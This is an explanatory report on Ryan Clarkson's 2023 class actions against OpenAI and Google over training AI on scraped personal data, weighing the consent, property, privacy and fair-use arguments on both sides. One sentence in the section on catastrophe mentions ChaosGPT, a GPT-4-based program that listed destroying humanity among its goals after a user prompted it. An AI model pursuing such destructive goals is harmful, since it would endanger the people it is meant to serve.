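# Ryan Clarkson's public arguments on consent, data ownership and AI developer accountability

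## Who Ryan Clarkson is and what he has said in public

Ryan Clarkson is an American trial lawyer and the managing partner of Clarkson Law Firm, which he founded in 2014. The firm is based in Malibu, California, and brings class actions for consumers and workers. He became more widely known in the summer of 2023, when his firm sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft on 28 June, and Google on 11 July. Both suits alleged that the companies had built commercial AI products from personal information copied from the internet without asking or paying anyone. In press statements, interviews and a signed essay, Clarkson argued that people keep their rights in what they post online, and that courts should restrain AI developers while legislators are still drafting laws.

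### From the car industry to consumer suits

Clarkson grew up in Wixom, a Detroit suburb that revolved around a Ford factory. In Clarkson Law Firm's *How Founder Ryan Clarkson Built a Law Firm for Underdogs*, a career interview, he describes himself as one of five children in a family where nobody had gone to college. He finished law school at Michigan State University in 2005 and spent several years defending car manufacturers. Doing that job well, he says, "often felt like I was denying someone justice". He then worked at a class-action firm for a couple of years before starting his own with a few cases. Co-founder Shireen Clarkson joined him soon after. Clarkson Law Firm now says it has 79 employees in the United States.

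Clarkson Law Firm made its name with cases about product labels. *Ryan Clarkson*, the biography on its website, lists a $3.7 million settlement with Nestlé over deceptive candy boxes, $7.8 million from the drinks company Celsius over a "No Preservatives" claim, and $9.2 million from a skincare brand over false labelling. It also mentions data breaches, though the one breach case it describes, against the benefits firm Keenan & Associates, dates from February 2024, after the AI suits had begun. Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, singles out his expertise in consumer class actions. Loss is much harder to identify in the AI suits than in the label cases, because a person whose old forum posts end up in a training set has no receipt showing a sum lost, as a shopper who bought a falsely labelled face cream would.

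"Together on AI" is the firm's public campaign, and its 2023 press releases already directed readers to the campaign website. Clarkson Law Firm's *The Case for Responsible AI* lists the five parts the campaign had by mid-2026: the taking of creative work, false advertising of AI features, insurers' use of AI to deny medical claims, the employment status of people who label training data, and chatbots that encourage suicide. The firm does not present the campaign as hostile to AI. Another version of the page, Clarkson Law Firm's *Together on AI*, opens with the line "We all believe in the power of AI". The campaign's largest announced success is a $250 million settlement with Apple over AI features that the company allegedly advertised falsely. That case extended the firm's earlier false-advertising work to a new product and was not about consent to training.

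### How a language model learns from scraped text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs an enormous amount of text. Developers get much of it by scraping, in which a program called a crawler requests a web page, saves the text, and follows the links to do the same on other pages. Often someone else has already done the scraping. Moreno (2024), in *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*, reported that nonprofit archives had assembled vast datasets from the internet and offered them for free, so AI companies did not have to request them.

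The developer then removes duplicates and junk and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. Repeated across billions or trillions of tokens, these small adjustments produce a system that can write fluent prose. The complaint against OpenAI alleged that the company had collected 300 billion words, according to Xie and Poritz (2023), in *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up ‘vast amounts’*.

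A trained model is a set of parameters, not a folder of documents, so deleting a post after training doesn't change it, and removing the influence of a single post is technically difficult. A model can still sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Popular Science's *Google stole data from millions of people to train AI, lawsuit says* notes that the complaint against Google alleged this about a book by one of the plaintiffs.

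An opt-in rule lets a developer use a person's data only after that person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it until the person objects. The timing of consent matters because an objection made after training comes too late for that model. Most people never change a default, so the choice of rule largely determines how much data developers can get.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a woman posts a long account of her illness on a health forum, and a developer scrapes it. She has several ways to object under US law, and they protect different things.

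A privacy claim concerns information about her, such as the diagnosis. She would have to show that the intrusion was serious and that she could reasonably expect the information to stay within a limited group, which is hard if anyone could open the page. A property claim treats her data as something she owns and copying it as a kind of theft. But she still has the data afterwards, and the forum's terms of use may already have given the site broad rights over it. Copyright protects her sentences, as original expression, but not the medical facts in them.

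Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission, is a defence to copyright claims but not to privacy claims. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is transformative, meaning that it uses the work for a new purpose. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI and Intellectual Property Theft* responds that if companies already pay to license content for training, free copying harms the market by depriving authors of that income. Judges have not settled the matter, though in June 2025 a federal court in California accepted Meta's fair use defence for training on copyrighted books, as Best Law Firms' *AI’s War in the Courtroom* records.

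The firm's 2023 suits relied heavily on privacy and property claims, unlike the copyright suits that authors were filing at the same time. Fortune (2023) called the claims "extremely, er, broad". In *OpenAI Class Action Likely to Increase Scrutiny of Webscraping and Data Collection*, two outside lawyers, Yannella and Dickens (2023), described the theories about people's rights in publicly available personal information as partly novel.

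### How a class action works and who gets paid

A class action starts with a complaint, in which a few named plaintiffs make allegations on behalf of everyone in the same position. At this stage the class is only proposed. The defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true. The judge can dismiss the complaint for good or with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiffs file a corrected one. If the claims survive, the two sides exchange evidence and the plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the class.

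Federal courts certify a class only if it is too large for separate suits, its members share common questions, the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and the other members are adequately represented. If the class wants money, the common questions must generally also outweigh the individual ones. That would be hard to show for a class that includes nearly everyone who has used the internet, because one member may have posted under a pseudonym, another may have accepted a platform's terms, and a third may appear only in a friend's photograph. Even in the more modest Nestlé candy suit, 21 months passed between certification and final approval of the settlement.

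Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work on contingency. Clients pay nothing in advance, and the firm covers the costs and earns a fee only if it wins or settles. The fee commonly comes out of the money the defendant pays, and a judge must approve it. Federal courts in California start from a benchmark of 25 percent and adjust it to the case. For example, the benchmark fee on a $250 million settlement would be $62.5 million for all the plaintiffs' lawyers together, though this is not the actual fee in the Apple case.

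Clarkson speaks as an advocate with a stake in the outcome. A ruling that people own their data would help his clients, and it would also open a very large market for firms like his. He also uses his campaign website to find clients, telling visitors that they need not be certain they have a case and inviting them to fill in a form. In *New PPI Report Warns*, a release from the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) attack "litigation for profit" and argue that private AI lawsuits without proof of harm would derail innovation and empower trial lawyers. They are writing for state legislators, not about Clarkson's cases, and a lawyer's fee is weak evidence of whether a claim is sound. Without contingency fees, hardly anyone would sue over a loss of a few dollars. But Clarkson's stake is a good reason to check his factual statements and to be careful with words like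 "theft" and "stolen", which describe what his firm set out to prove.

### The public record

Clarkson's statements on AI training cluster in the weeks after each filing. The list includes coverage that readers may take for his own words.

- About June 2023, signed essay. In Clarkson Law Firm's *The AI Arms Race and Why We Need to Come Together Now*, he compares AI with nuclear weapons, supports a temporary pause in commercial development, and says courts must apply existing law because government moves too slowly.
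- 28 June 2023, press release. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, he says that OpenAI and Microsoft released a technology they admit they do not fully understand.
- 28 June 2023, The Washington Post. People never intended their information for a language model, he told the paper, according to Dupré, in *OpenAI Sued for Using Everybody’s Writing to Train AI*.
- 28 June 2023, Bloomberg. Xie and Poritz quote the complaint, not Clarkson.
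- Summer 2023, Yahoo and Law360. Clarkson Law Firm's *In the Media* lists a Yahoo interview with him about the OpenAI suit. Law360's *Inside The Young LA Firm Taking On ChatGPT Over Privacy* profiles the firm.
- 11 July 2023, press release. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Google Data Harvesting Lawsuit Filed*, he says that Google harvested data in secret and does not own what people share online.
- 11 July 2023, CNN. Google should let people opt out of AI training and still use the internet, he told Thorbecke, in *Google hit with lawsuit alleging it stole data from millions of users*.
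- Probably mid-July 2023, The New York Times. He calls resistance to scraping a "data rebellion". Clarkson Law Firm credits the paper without a date; the likely source is a story that Benton Institute's *‘Not for Machines to Harvest’* (2023) lists.
- October 2023, reply to Google's request to dismiss the suit. Nobody has a legal right simply to take people's data, he says in TweakTown's *Google is terrified of a lawsuit that may stop all AI development*.
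- Probably autumn 2023, Law.com. The firm's attorneys discuss the future of AI litigation after dropping their first OpenAI suit, according to the press list of Clarkson Law Firm.
- 2024, Law360. Law360's *Calif. Firm Takes On AI, Dating Apps And 'Dopamine Culture'* is again a profile of the firm.
- Undated, television and podcast. Fox News' *This lawsuit is about 'Big AI's theft of everyone's personal information'* takes its title from his words. He is also the guest on Audible's *How Will AI Impact The World?*.

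### Who said which line

Some of the best-known lines in this dispute come from Timothy Giordano, a partner at the firm who now chairs its litigation practice. He said "'Publicly available' has never meant free to use for any purpose" in both the press release on the Google suit and his interview with CNN. He also said "Our data is our property, our data is valuable" in the OpenAI release of June 2023, and repeated the idea to CNN in July. In October, TweakTown attributed nearly the same words to Clarkson, as his response to the motion to dismiss that Berg (2023) reported on the 18th in *Google Slams Data-Scraping Suit As 'Anti-AI Polemic'*. TweakTown is a trade site and gives no source for the quotation. On this evidence, Giordano used the line first and Clarkson took it up. A similar slogan, that the internet is not "free for the taking", does not appear in either press release or in Clarkson's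 essay, and there is no good reason to attribute it to him.

The complaints can also be mistaken for Clarkson's own statements. Daily Journal's *OpenAI accused of illegal information gathering* (2023) introduces a sentence from the OpenAI complaint as something Clarkson "wrote", but Clarkson Law Firm filed that complaint under the names of six of its lawyers. Some wording also appears in more than one document. The press release attributes the statement that Google "does not own the internet" to Clarkson, while Legal Reader quotes it from the lawsuit. His remark about companies that do not understand their own technology appears almost word for word in his essay. Lawyers draft a complaint for their clients and include every theory that might survive, so a sentence in it is weak evidence of what any one of them would defend in an interview.

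In the same CNN story, Giordano and Clarkson made statements that imply different consent rules. Giordano said data is property, which would require a company to get the owner's permission before collecting or using it. Clarkson asked Google for a chance to opt out, which would let the company proceed unless the owner objected.

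## The OpenAI suit: consent and payment for training data

Two weeks earlier, on 28 June 2023, Clarkson's firm had filed *P.M. v. OpenAI* in the federal court for northern California. The firm left the same choice open there, arguing that nobody had agreed to the use of their posts as training data, yet asking for a right to opt out. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) runs to more than 150 pages and makes fifteen legal claims, including negligence, invasion of privacy and larceny. None is for copyright infringement, although some press coverage described the case partly as a copyright suit. The sixteen plaintiffs, identified only by their initials, include a nurse, three actors and a six-year-old boy. Clarkson signed the complaint for the firm. The firm later dropped this suit and filed another, but the June complaint sets out at length the argument for consent that he was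 making in public.

### Why OpenAI came first

Google, Facebook and other companies were also training models on scraped text. In The Washington Post's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Faces Class Action Over How It Used People’s Data* (2023), Clarkson explained why he sued OpenAI first. "They're the company that ignited this AI arms race," he said, which made OpenAI "the natural first target". ChatGPT had attracted wide public interest, and bigger companies had hurried to release their own chatbots.

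In the complaint, the firm also accuses OpenAI of breaking promises. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit business in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft that year and another $10 billion in early 2023, and reached a valuation of about $29 billion.

All this is a reason to choose a particular defendant, but it has little to do with consent. If copying a family recipe without asking is wrong, it is just as wrong for a company that started building AI late.

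### From posting to training

Suppose that in 2012 a woman put her grandmother's plum cake recipe on a cooking site. She added that the family now halves the sugar because her mother has diabetes. Some years later OpenAI copied the page and trained a model on it. Clarkson Law Firm would reason about her case in these steps:

1. She posted for a purpose. She wanted other cooks to make the cake, and she wrote for the people who read that site.
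2. She could reasonably expect obscurity. Few strangers would find the page, fewer would remember it ten years on, and hardly anyone would go to the trouble of gathering everything she had ever posted.
3. Scraping removed that protection. A crawler collects the recipe, the remark about her mother and her posts elsewhere at very little cost, and together they can reveal things that no single post does.
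4. OpenAI's purpose was different from hers. It used the text to build a product for sale.
5. She could not agree to a use she did not know about. OpenAI gave no notice, so she had no reason to take the page down, and by the time ChatGPT appeared the training was over.

The firm concludes that making the page public was not consent to training. It draws much of this argument from Geoffrey Xiao's 2021 law-journal article on scraping.

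It applies the same reasoning to intermediaries. One of the five datasets the firm lists as ChatGPT's training material is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. The firm alleges that the nonprofit offers these copies for research and education, and did not have consent from the people whose pages it copied. Another dataset came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Even if the woman never used Reddit, a stranger's link to her cake in such a post would have been enough to include it.

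Clarkson told The Washington Post more briefly that the information was "never intended to be utilized by a large language model". That is almost certainly true of anything posted in 2012, but it does not by itself show that training on the information was wrong. The woman also did not intend a search engine to index her post about the cake, or a linguist to count the adjectives in it, and few people would say that either wronged her. Clarkson therefore needs the complaint's further points about scale, secrecy and combined data, which give reasons to treat training differently from other uses she never planned.

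The fact that she did not consent also does not show that OpenAI needed her consent. A café owner who finds the recipe and sells the cake uses it commercially, without notice and for a purpose she never had in mind, but he generally owes her nothing. The firm has to base its argument on a right she holds. A privacy claim fits the sentence about her mother's diabetes fairly well, but hardly fits the quantity of flour at all. A property claim, which the firm also made, would cover both.

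The firm's examples are stronger than the ordinary case. A San Francisco artist called Lapine found clinical photographs of her body in a scraped dataset, but they came from her medical file, so her case does not depend on whether posting something online implies consent to its use. The firm also compares OpenAI with Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photos to build a facial-recognition service. Clearview's customers submit a face to identify a person, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for a plum cake recipe normally gets a new text that names nobody, though the firm alleges that OpenAI filters personal details poorly.

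Clarkson Law Firm cites a 2017 Consumer Reports survey as evidence of what people expect. In it, 92 percent of Americans wanted internet companies to get consent before selling or sharing their data. The firm also notes that 94 percent of American iPhone users refused tracking once Apple required apps to ask permission. These figures show that people value a real choice, but the figures predate ChatGPT and mostly concern data that people had not published themselves.

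The case is more conventional for people who gave their data to OpenAI directly. Say the woman signs up for ChatGPT in 2023 and asks it to scale the recipe up for forty guests. The sign-up terms let OpenAI use her chats to improve its services. The firm argues that small grey links on a sign-up page do not create a binding agreement. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company would not train on customers' data, while the written terms limited that promise to customers who connect their own software to the model. These arguments about misleading notices resemble the label cases for which the firm became known, and the firm can make them without a new theory about public posts.

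The firm's consent argument implies an opt-in rule, but the remedies it requested are milder. It demanded an end to "illegal" scraping, and also asked that OpenAI let everyone opt out and "delete (or compensate for)" the data it already had. A company that can pay instead of deleting data doesn't need permission to use it. This concession is practical because particular data is hard to remove from a trained model, but it makes the amount of compensation very important.

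### Putting a price on a recipe

Clarkson Law Firm begins its case for payment by noting that companies already buy personal data. It cites apps that let people sell their own data, Facebook's offer to pay users for voice recordings, and an estimate that a single internet user's information is worth $15 to $40. By another estimate, a person's online identity sells for $1,200 on the dark web.

These prices are for different things. An advertiser pays to predict what the woman will buy and a criminal pays for the chance to impersonate her, but neither is paying for the cake. The firm asks for the "fair market value" of each person's contribution to the models, but leaves the amount to expert witnesses.

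An expert would find it hard to put a price on her recipe. ChatGPT would write about plum cake just as well without it, so the page alone is worth almost nothing. But ChatGPT could hardly write a recipe if its training data contained none. The value lies in the collection, and there is no obvious way to divide it among millions of contributors.

The law of unjust enrichment offers a way round this, because a claim depends on what the defendant gained, not on what each plaintiff lost. The firm cites a 2020 appeal ruling in a case against Facebook, where the court held that people can have a stake in unjustly earned profits whether or not they had planned to sell their data. That helps a woman who never thought of selling her recipe, but the Facebook case was about secretly tracked browsing, whereas her page was public.

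The "data dividend" follows from this idea. OpenAI and Microsoft would pay a percentage of gross revenues from their AI products into a fund, and an outside administrator would distribute the money to the class for as long as the products earned money from the data. The firm cited Altman's talk of capturing much of the world's wealth through AI and redistributing it, and wrote that the redistribution "should begin now".

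The $3 billion figure comes from the complaint's paragraph on jurisdiction. Federal courts can hear class actions of this type only if more than $5 million is in dispute, and the firm put the amount at $3 billion without showing a calculation. In its list of demands, it asked for damages "in an amount to be determined at trial", so the $3 billion is neither the amount it demanded nor a limit on damages. For one New York claim alone, the firm sought at least $50 per person.

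Still, for a sense of scale, $3 billion shared equally among 100 million people is $30 each. That is within the firm's range of $15 to $40, although the firm does not connect the two. The class could be much larger, since it would include everyone in the United States whose personal information the companies had taken without consent. With 300 million members, each would get $10. Payment by the word would not help the woman either, since $3 billion spread over the alleged 300 billion words is one cent a word, or $2 for a 200-word recipe.

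A yearly dividend would have started even lower. The complaint cites OpenAI's projections of $200 million in revenue for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. The firm did not specify a percentage, so the 10 percent used in the table is an assumption.

| Money to share among 100 million people | Each person gets |
|---|---|
| $3 billion, before legal fees | $30.00 |
| $3 billion, after a 25 percent fee | $22.50 |
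| 10 percent of $200 million in yearly revenue | $0.20 |
| 10 percent of $1 billion in yearly revenue | $1.00 |

Sending someone twenty cents may well cost more than twenty cents. At the same rate, every additional $10 billion of yearly revenue would add $10 per person, so the dividend could become noticeable if the business grew enough, but it would not replace anyone's wages. Payment would affect the developer far more, since $3 billion would have been fifteen times OpenAI's projected revenue for 2023. The scheme makes more sense as a charge on companies that scrape data than as income for the people whose data they scrape.

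### The licence to the website

Katherine Gardner, an intellectual-property lawyer at Gunderson Dettmer, thought that people who had simply posted or commented online would find it very difficult to claim payment. She told The Washington Post that people who put content on a website generally grant the site "a very broad license" to use it in any way. She thought artists might have a case if they could show that a developer had trained on their copyrighted work. Gardner's firm mostly works for tech start-ups, so she too represents one side of the market.

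Clarkson Law Firm has a partial answer, which is that the woman gave her licence to the cooking site, not to OpenAI. According to the complaint, the website operators had not agreed to the scraping either, and OpenAI broke the terms of use of various sites. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had publicly objected to OpenAI taking the site's data for free. A licence given to a site does not automatically cover another company that ignores the site's rules.

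This answer helps the website more than the woman. If OpenAI broke the cooking site's terms, the site has the more obvious grievance. The site can also sell access, and it doesn't need to ask her if its licence is broad enough. Huffman was speaking as a seller when he said that Reddit did not need to "give all of that value" away for free. If OpenAI had paid the cooking site, it would have had permission, but the woman would still not have been paid or consulted.

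The firm could argue that she never really accepted the site's terms, as it argued about OpenAI's grey links. But it would then be attacking the same kind of document it accuses OpenAI of breaching. Gardner's objection largely holds on payment for ordinary posters, but it is weaker on privacy, because permission to publish a recipe does not obviously include permission to combine a mother's diagnosis with everything else the family has put online.

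Bruce Schneier (2023), another early reader of the complaint, was torn. In *Class-Action Lawsuit for Scraping Data without Permission*, a post on his security blog, he wanted training to be "a protected fair use of public data" and also wanted everyone "to be compensated" for the human ability to produce language. These wishes conflict under existing law because fair use requires no payment. A rule that allows the copying and sets a fee would reconcile them, like the one in US law for musicians who record a cover of a published song.

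The data dividend resembles such a fee, so the complaint partly meets Schneier's second wish. It does less for his first, because a strict consent rule would make any large public archive very hard to build. The firm objects mainly to commercial use and says that research could continue, but it also faults Common Crawl for lacking people's consent.

Schneier added that he expected text from before ChatGPT to become more valuable, because people had certainly written it and researchers had found that models trained on other models' output deteriorate over successive generations. A cake recipe from 2012 would qualify. However, models deteriorate much less when developers keep human text in the training data, and her share would still be tiny even if the whole collection sold for more.

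### Consent and catastrophe

The complaint opens with a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation. The firm then compares AI to a plane that "over half" of surveyed experts think has at least a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on board. The complaint's footnote gives the share as half, and the risk it describes includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Later pages cover malware, autonomous weapons and ChaosGPT, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that listed the destruction of humanity among its goals after a user told it to be destructive.

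The firm connects these dangers to data. It says OpenAI put people in a "zone of risk" by permanently entangling their information with unpredictable products. It also says nobody agreed to the use of their information to build a future of mass unemployment. When it announced the suit, Clarkson Law Firm similarly alleged that people had not consented to the use of their data for purposes such as autonomous weapons. Clarkson's own statement that day was about the safety risk of companies releasing a technology they do not fully understand, and did not mention consent.

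The consent argument does not depend on this connection. If OpenAI should have asked before copying the recipe, it should have asked even if ChatGPT were harmless. A dangerous model would also be no safer if every cook had agreed. A company could train one entirely on text it had paid for, and people who had never posted anything would face the same risk as everyone else.

The link to jobs is more relevant. One plaintiff, a software engineer, had spent years answering technical questions on the forum Stack Overflow and feared that OpenAI had used his answers to build something that would make engineers like him obsolete. A person might happily help strangers for free but refuse to help train a replacement, so people have a concrete reason to care what their posts are used for, whether or not AI threatens civilisation.

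The firm's warnings of catastrophe mainly supported its request for a freeze on commercial use. They fit poorly with its proposed data dividend, which would be paid from gross revenues and so give millions of people a small financial interest in the growth of products that the firm called an existential threat.

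## The Google suit: who owns what people post, and the charge of opposing innovation

The suit against Google, *J.L. v. Alphabet*, carried over the argument from purpose and the demand for data dividends, but Clarkson's own statement about it dealt mostly with ownership. His firm filed it on 11 July 2023 for eight people identified by their initials. *Google Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Use of Private, Copyrighted Data* lists a best-selling author and a 13-year-old among them. It describes two proposed classes, one of everyone in the United States whose personal information Google took without consent and one of everyone who owns a US copyright in a work Google used for training. Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* records that in September the plaintiffs dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its AI subsidiary, DeepMind, leaving Google as the only defendant.

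According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI*, the firm alleged that Google had trained its model on about 1.56 trillion words, five times the figure in the OpenAI complaint. Akin's *Class Action Suit Challenges Google Data Scraping and AI Use* (2023) puts the alleged damages at nearly $5 billion. The firm also alleged that Google had used Gmail messages and text from subscription websites. If it had, the case for consent would be much easier to make, because people who send private emails have not published them. The case is harder for Clarkson to make about public sources, the only ones Google acknowledged using.

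### A new line in the privacy policy

Google changed its privacy policy on 1 July 2023, three days after the OpenAI suit and ten days before the Google suit. In the old text, Google said it used public information to "help train Google's language models and build features like Google Translate", as Silicon Republic reported. The new text covered "AI models" in general and named Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Clarkson's firm called the change "a blatant admission" of unlawful scraping and alleged that it gave Google "ownership rights over anything online". Google's spokesperson Christa Muldoon replied that the company had "long been transparent", according to Tech Newsday's *Google scrapes public data to train AI* (2023), and that the update only clarified that the policy included newer services.

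The old wording does not fully support either side. Clarkson said that Google had harvested data in secret for years "without providing notice to anyone", but the policy had mentioned training language models since at least the previous December. However, a person who knew Google Translate had little reason to foresee a chatbot that writes essays.

Neither version shows that the public consented. Suppose a father posts a photograph of his daughter's birthday party on his blog. He may never have opened a Google account, and Google can't acquire rights over his blog by announcing on its own website that it will use it. In the announcement, Google describes a practice that may or may not be lawful, but it doesn't claim to own what people post.

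### What it would mean to own a photograph of a birthday party

On the day of filing, Clarkson said that "Google does not own the internet" and that it does not own people's creative works, "expressions of our personhood" or pictures of their children simply because people share them online. This is true, but Google had not claimed otherwise. Its position was that it may use public material without owning it. A passer-by who sketches a house doesn't own it either, but the owner generally can't stop him.

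Clarkson therefore has to say what the father owns. In its complaint, the firm describes property in personal data as the right to possess, use, profit from and sell the data, and to exclude others from it. The right to sell the data, the right to exclude others from it and the right to be paid for it would each give the father something different.

A right to exclude would let him forbid Google to copy the picture and the caption. If he took the picture, copyright already gives him much of this right over it, subject to fair use. A right to exclude others from facts, such as who came to the party, would be largely new. It would also create conflicts, because the other parents have as good a claim as he does to information about their children. If each of them could exclude everyone else, he would need five families' permission to post the photograph.

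A right to sell has the opposite defect. Someone who sells a bicycle has no further say in who rides it, but the daughter may well mind at twenty what her father sold when she was seven. Schneier, in *The Problem with Treating Data as a Commodity*, recommends a paper from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which argues that people keep an interest in their personal information even if they choose to "sell" it, and that property rules fail to recognise this. A privacy right, unlike ordinary ownership, can outlast a sale.

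A right to be paid is the most workable of these and the weakest, because the father could claim money from Google but would have no control over the picture.

The firm's main authority for the property claim is *Calhoun v. Google*, a 2021 ruling from the same federal district. The plaintiffs, who used Google's Chrome browser, alleged that it had sent Google their data even though they had not turned on syncing with a Google account. The judge recognised a property interest in personal information. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate who campaigned for data payments, had urged this result in *Brief of Andrew Yang and DDP as Amici Curiae* (Yang, 2020), where he argued that California's constitutional right to privacy had grown to include property in data.

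*Calhoun* does support the firm, but only narrowly. The judge was only ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the case, like the 2020 Facebook ruling that the firm cited against OpenAI, was about private browsing records, not public pages.

Years later, a judge reached Clarkson's conclusion about Google in an unrelated case. Google had sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results. Google's *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* accused SerpApi of violating "the choices of websites and rightsholders" about access to their content. In 2026 the judge dismissed the suit, finding that Google owned none of the content in those results, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Google Won't Give Up Odd War Against AI Web Scraping*. Google's lack of ownership prevented it from blocking another scraper, but did not give the father a way to keep Google out.

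### Linking to a work and replacing it

Giordano gave Thorbecke a better argument than the one about ownership. He conceded that Google's search engine also copies the web, but said it can "serve up an attributed link to your work" that leads someone to buy it or engage with it. A model trained on the same work, he argued, produces "an alternative version", which reduces people's need to buy the original.

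This explains why many people who welcome one Google crawler resent the other. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) describes the old arrangement as an exchange in which websites let crawlers in and got visitors in return. This also fits Google's best precedent. According to CoinGeek's *Google asks court to dismiss AI data scraping class action*, an appeals court held in 2015 that Google could scan whole books to build a searchable archive, a use the judges called highly transformative. Readers of that archive saw snippets, which are a poor substitute for a book.

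Giordano's contrast works well for the best-selling author, who complained that Google had trained Bard on a pirated PDF of her book, and that Bard would summarise it chapter by chapter and offer to reproduce the text. It helps the father very little, since nobody was going to buy his birthday photograph and no chatbot competes with it. By accepting search, Giordano also gives up the strong form of the property claim, because if people could exclude everyone from what they post, a search engine would need permission too. She makes the legality of copying depend on its effects, which is close to how fair use already works.

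### Opting out and asking first

Clarkson told CNN that Google should let people opt out and still use the internet. The complaint demanded the same for Google's users and for "everyday internet users". Yet he had also objected that Google took the data without anyone's consent, and a month later he went further. "I think we need to totally rebuild the way in which informed consent operates," he said in Axios' *Terms-of-service land grab* (2023). He called terms of service "a form of coercion" and complained that companies stretch consent given for one purpose to cover others. If clicking "agree" under pressure is not real consent, then failing to opt out is even less so.

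The two rules would ask quite different things of a developer.

| Situation | Opt-out | Prior consent |
|---|---|---|
| The father does nothing | Google may train on his blog | Google must leave his blog out |
| Before collecting data | Offer a way to object and check for objections | Find whoever can agree, ask them and keep a record |
| The next model | Leave out those who objected | Use only material from those who agreed |
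| A model already trained | Little changes unless the developer removes the data's influence or retrains | The developer must obtain permission late, retrain or withdraw the model |

Opting out is difficult. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that websites use to admit or refuse crawlers, but Brookings points out that it can't specify what a crawler may do with the pages. In September 2023 Google added a separate setting, Google-Extended, that lets a site refuse AI training and stay in search results. This was close to what Clarkson had asked for, except that whoever runs the site makes the choice. The father can use it if he controls his blog's settings, but the grandmother who reposts the picture on a social network can't.

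The milder demand has a plausible legal reason. The firm alleged that Google should have registered as a data broker under California law, and that its failure to register denied people their rights to delete their information and opt out of its use. The state's general privacy statute is mostly an opt-out law, so a lawyer who relies on it will tend to ask for an opt-out. The statute also largely exempts information that people have made public themselves, which is a serious problem for the father.

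For models already trained, neither rule has an easy remedy. Penn Engineering reports that Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three researchers at Amazon have discussed "disgorgement" techniques for purging unwanted content from a model. Lawyers also use the word for a court order that makes the company delete the whole model. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that such an order can be a "grossly disproportionate penalty", because it applies however little the illicit data contributed. That is plainly right if the only illicit item is one birthday photograph, but less obviously so for a class that includes nearly everyone, since the firm alleged that Google had no permission for most of the data.

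Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, examines The New York Times's attempt to obtain a deletion order against OpenAI. A settlement can require much less. When the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, it also promised to delete only files, namely pirated books and the copies made from them, as Andrews explains in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*.

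Clarkson could reconcile his two positions by treating the opt-out as an immediate first step and prior consent as the rule for future models. He did not describe them that way to CNN or Axios.

### Google's defence

Halimah DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, called the claims "baseless" the day after the filing became news. She said Google had "been clear for years" that it trained models on public sources such as the open web and public datasets, and that it did so responsibly. She added that "American law supports using public information to create new beneficial uses". In July 2023 no US court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use, so she was predicting the law more than describing it.

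The fuller answer came on 17 October 2023 in a motion to dismiss. "Using publicly available information to learn is not stealing," Google wrote, and it denied that this was an invasion of privacy or copyright infringement either. The Fashion Law's *Google Angling for Dismissal in AI Lawsuit Accusing it of “Stealing” Data* (2023) sets out the objections:

- The plaintiffs had not specified which personal information Google took, whether it appeared in any output, or how it had harmed them.
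- They could not claim an invasion of privacy over information that they admitted was public.
- They had no property interest in that information, and Google had not deprived them of it.
- Their property-based claims were "copyright claims masquerading as state law property claims", and federal copyright law overrides state claims of that kind.
- The author had to show that Bard's output was substantially similar to her book, and had not tried to.

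Google also called much of the complaint "doomsday predictions about AI". In a second motion in February 2024, covered in Law360's *Google Says UCL, Other Claims In AI Training Lawsuit Fail* (2024), it said it had adequately disclosed that the data might be used.

The demand for specifics is only partly fair. The father can describe his photograph, but he can't easily prove that Google trained on it, because Google holds the training data. He ought to be able to say how the training hurt him, though ordinary posters have the least to offer on that point.

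The copyright objection weakens the ownership argument most. If the father complains that the photograph was copied, Google replies that copyright law applies instead of state property law. If he complains about the facts in the caption, copyright doesn't protect them, and Google denies that he owns them. Google did not raise this objection against the privacy claim, which suggests that a privacy claim over the school's name has better prospects than an ownership claim.

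Google's slogan has a weakness too, because a developer copies the page before any training begins, whereas a neighbour who reads the blog learns the girl's age without making a copy. The two sides dispute whether the law permits that copy, so calling it learning does not settle the question. Neil Turkewitz, a consultant quoted by The Fashion Law, accused Google of deliberately conflating "publicly available" with "non-proprietary". The outlet's example is Books3, a dataset of some 196,000 pirated books that anyone could download, although the books still belonged to their authors.

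### The sledgehammer and the freeze

In the best-known line of its motion, Google warned that the suit, by cutting off public data for training, "would take a sledgehammer not just to Google's services" but to the whole idea of generative AI. Google also wrote of the technology's "unprecedented promise to advance the human condition".

Clarkson replied, according to TweakTown, that making "mass theft" of personal information a commercial norm is "wildly irresponsible and short-sighted". This repeats the accusation but does not answer the warning. If generative AI really couldn't exist without free public data, someone who values both AI and consent would want to know which should take priority. His remarks to Axios, about people who "feel powerless against big tech companies", did not address the burden on developers either.

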